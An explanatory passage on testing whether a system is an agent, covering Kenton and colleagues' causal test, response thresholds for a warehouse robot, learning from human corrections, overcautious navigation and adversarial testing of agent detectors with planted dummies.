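An experiment like this can quickly overcome a low base rate. Suppose only one mouse in 50 is real. Once the cheese has moved and the mice have had time to learn, a real mouse goes left on 90% of runs, while worn springs make a clockwork one veer left on 5%. One left turn raises the probability that the mouse is real from 2% to 27%, and a second raises it to 87% if the runs are independent.

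The test also avoids two weaknesses that Kenton and colleagues see in Orseau and colleagues' approach. First, a single choice between left and right is too little behaviour for a goal to compress. Second, something can suit a purpose perfectly by accident, like a rock that happens to block a pipe. The test rules out the rock because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

### What the test assumes

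Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents and goals, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, so they must know about it. If the mouse can't smell that the cheese has moved, the procedure mistakes it for an object without goals. Agents must also have a fixed way of breaking ties, so that they never switch for no reason. Finally, the experimenter must be able to set each rule freely, which is possible in a simulation but not in a storm or a stock market.

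The procedure also assumes that only decisions adapt in the way the test looks for, which comes close to assuming the answer. It requires each agent to have its own goals, too. In one of the paper's examples, a robot assists a human and shares the human's goal, and the procedure merges them into one agent. This failure is awkward for alignment, where people are trying to build machines that share their users' goals.

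The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the real decision, the procedure labels its effects as decisions. For example, if a child turns the clockwork mouse round whenever the cheese moves, and the variables don't include the child's action, the mouse seems to decide for itself. If the experimenter leaves out the real goal, the procedure labels a cause of that goal as the goal. Without the variable "gets the cheese", the mouse seems to want to be in the right-hand square, and someone who wanted to please it might put it there without any cheese.

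Critics also point out that the test doesn't allow for degrees of agency, so the slightest adaptation counts as agency. It ignores time as well, although a real animal needs several runs to notice a change, and an experimenter who stops early will miss a slow learner. Finally, the test requires variables such as "the mouse's choice" to be defined already. In a video, no single pixel adapts to anything, so someone must first work out which pixels are the mouse.

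The most contentious question is whether trained AI systems count as agents. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it can no longer adapt, but that the policy and its training process together are. Yet a language model with fixed weights can read that gravity has been halved in a game and work out a new way to jump. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the experimenter treats that reasoning as part of a fixed policy or as the process that chooses one. I think it should count, because its behaviour adapts to what its actions lead to, and people who have to deal with it need to know that.

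A reader of Kenton and colleagues' online summary made the related objection that a capable agent can change its policy after a single event, so one run can't be separated from the rules behind it as cleanly as the procedure requires. The reader also argued that a rule is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it directly and people know it only from behaviour.

The number of experiments is also a problem. A system with ten variables has ten rules behind them, and if each of these 20 things had two settings, checking every pair against every combination of the others could take about 100 million comparisons. Faster methods exist, as Kenton and colleagues note, but they rest on further assumptions. The idea is probably most useful for one well-chosen experiment, such as moving the cheese, on one suspicious system.

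### Caution, questions and obedience

Even a well-calibrated learner often assigns a middling probability to an agent being present, and it must still choose how to respond. The probability that justifies a response depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would cause, so different responses have different thresholds. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a warehouse robot that may have a person nearby.

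| Response | Harm if nobody is there | Harm of not responding if someone is | Respond above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Stop and ask who is there | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Rearrange its work to suit the person | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Follow the person's instructions | 99 | 1 | 99% |

After the detector reports an agent, the probability that one is present is 16%, so the robot should slow down and ask. If it had assumed even odds before the report, it would estimate the probability at 90% and also start rearranging its work, even though the cause is usually a draught.

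Evidence that an agent is present is not evidence that it has authority, so passing the threshold for obedience shouldn't be enough for the robot to obey. A burglar is certainly a person, but the robot shouldn't open the safe for him. The robot needs to check separately who an agent is before obeying it or letting it influence what the robot does. It doesn't need this check before slowing down, because it shouldn't run over anyone, whether or not they have authority.

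Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses for a robot that doesn't understand a push. If it is working together with the person, it can stop and ask. If it is doing a job by itself, it can dismiss the push and carry on. Or it can learn from the push in proportion to its confidence:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (change the push makes to the features)

The weights record how much each feature matters, α sets the speed of learning, and w is the probability that something on the robot's list explains the push. If w is 0.3, the robot learns 30% as much as it would if it were certain.

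Ignoring the push altogether seems dangerous. Someone might shove the arm aside because a toddler has crawled behind it, and nothing on the robot's list would explain that correction. The robot is right not to conclude anything about cups and tables, but it should certainly stop moving. When its confidence is low, the robot should learn less from people and be more careful around them.

Questions help more when they target what the robot has not been taught well. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot show people two possible movements and ask which they preferred. The robot kept what it had learned about features that people had taught well, discarded what it had learned about neglected ones, and assumed that irrelevant ones hardly mattered, so its questions concentrated on the neglected features. In simulation, after five questions it did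 13% better on average than a standard method that relied on the original demonstrations throughout.

This depends on a correct diagnosis. When the robot wrongly concluded that people had neglected a feature, it discarded good information and performed worse at first. Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, with good results, but they gave the robot the right diagnosis in advance. In simulations where the robot kept directing attention to one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

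Too much caution also causes problems. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made predictions based on β fast enough for a real robot to cross a room with five people in it. With several people nearby, the places they might go covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too timid. The researchers had to add the assumption that people standing still would not suddenly move fast. Near misses still happened, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and flaws in the model. People also often changed course because of the robot, which made them harder to predict. A robot that slows down for every 1% suspicion may never get across a crowded room, so designers need to consider the total delay from all such slowdowns.

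### Testing against people who cheat

A learner can do very well on all these measures with ordinary data and still fail as soon as someone tries to fool it. Suppose the warehouse has 50,000 movements in a year, and the detector makes 5,800 reports, 900 of them true. A rival firm then hides 50 heated dummies in the aisles to stop the robots, and the detector reports every one. The share of true reports falls only from 15.5% to 15.4%, so the reliability table barely changes, even though the detector was wrong about every dummy.

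Planted cues therefore need a separate score. The owners could hire testers, tell them how the detector works, and give them a budget and a goal, such as getting a robot to follow a false instruction. The owners should record how much each kind of success costs, because a cue protects the learner only while faking it costs more than the deception would gain. The testers should also try to pass off their own movements as draughts, since a learner that has become strict about dummies may overlook a burglar who moves slowly. Each fix then needs a new attack, preferably by different people, because the detector may have learned only to recognise the previous dummies.

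Fakes are less rewarding if robots respond only in limited ways to a weak suspicion that someone is there. A dummy might slow a robot down, but it can't give the robot orders. Slowing robots down may be all that the rival wants, though, and 50 dummies could do it all night. The robots could send someone to look, or change what the suspected person's actions lead to and see if it adapts. A dummy would fail that second test, but a dummy on wheels would pass if someone steered it by radio. The robot would then correctly detect an agent but wrongly place it in aisle six.

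### The case for trying agency first

These remedies mostly make a learner slower to believe in agents. The biologist Michael Levin argues in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) that too much reluctance is also a mistake. He holds that experiments should determine how much agency a system has, and that the right description is the one that gives the best prediction and control for the least effort. To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its parts, but one can change a thermostat's setting, reward a dog, or give a person reasons. A scientist who assumes that living tissue is like the clock won't look for a setting to change.

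Levin's examples come largely from biology. When experimenters scramble the positions of a tadpole's eyes, jaws and nostrils, the organs move along unusual paths but still form a largely normal frog's face. A fixed set of movements would have produced a scrambled face. Describing the tissue as working towards a target shape suggests looking for where the tissue stores the target and trying to change it, an experiment that the fixed-movement description doesn't suggest.

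This is compatible with a low prior for agency, because testing a hypothesis doesn't require believing it. In a laboratory, a false alarm leads to a failed experiment, while a miss may mean overlooking a simple way to regrow a limb. That difference is a good reason to test for agency often, but not to think that agency is common or that the tissue should have a say in decisions.

Trying many goals, however, makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit by luck. Suppose each wrong goal has a 1% chance of fitting a device's behaviour. A scientist who tries 20 wrong goals on each device will find at least one that fits for about 18% of devices. If the scientist then uses that goal to predict the result of a new experiment, the prediction has only a 1% chance of being right by luck. Levin's approach therefore needs new experiments even more than a strict one does.

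To choose between a generous setting and a strict one, researchers could test a learner with each setting on the same systems, whose nature the researchers already know. These should include ordinary devices, familiar agents, unusual agents such as the tadpole's tissue, and fakes. Before each experiment, both learners predict what the system will do when its actions start to have different effects. The researchers score these predictions with the logarithmic rule and add up the harm and benefit of the actions each learner would have taken based on them, including the expense of checking false leads.

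If the generous learner finds five more agents, worth 20 units each, and follows 60 more false leads, each losing 1 unit, it comes out 40 units ahead. If each false lead loses 3 units, it ends up 80 behind. A biology laboratory and a bank could therefore run the same test and rightly choose opposite settings if they value the agents they find and the false leads they follow differently.
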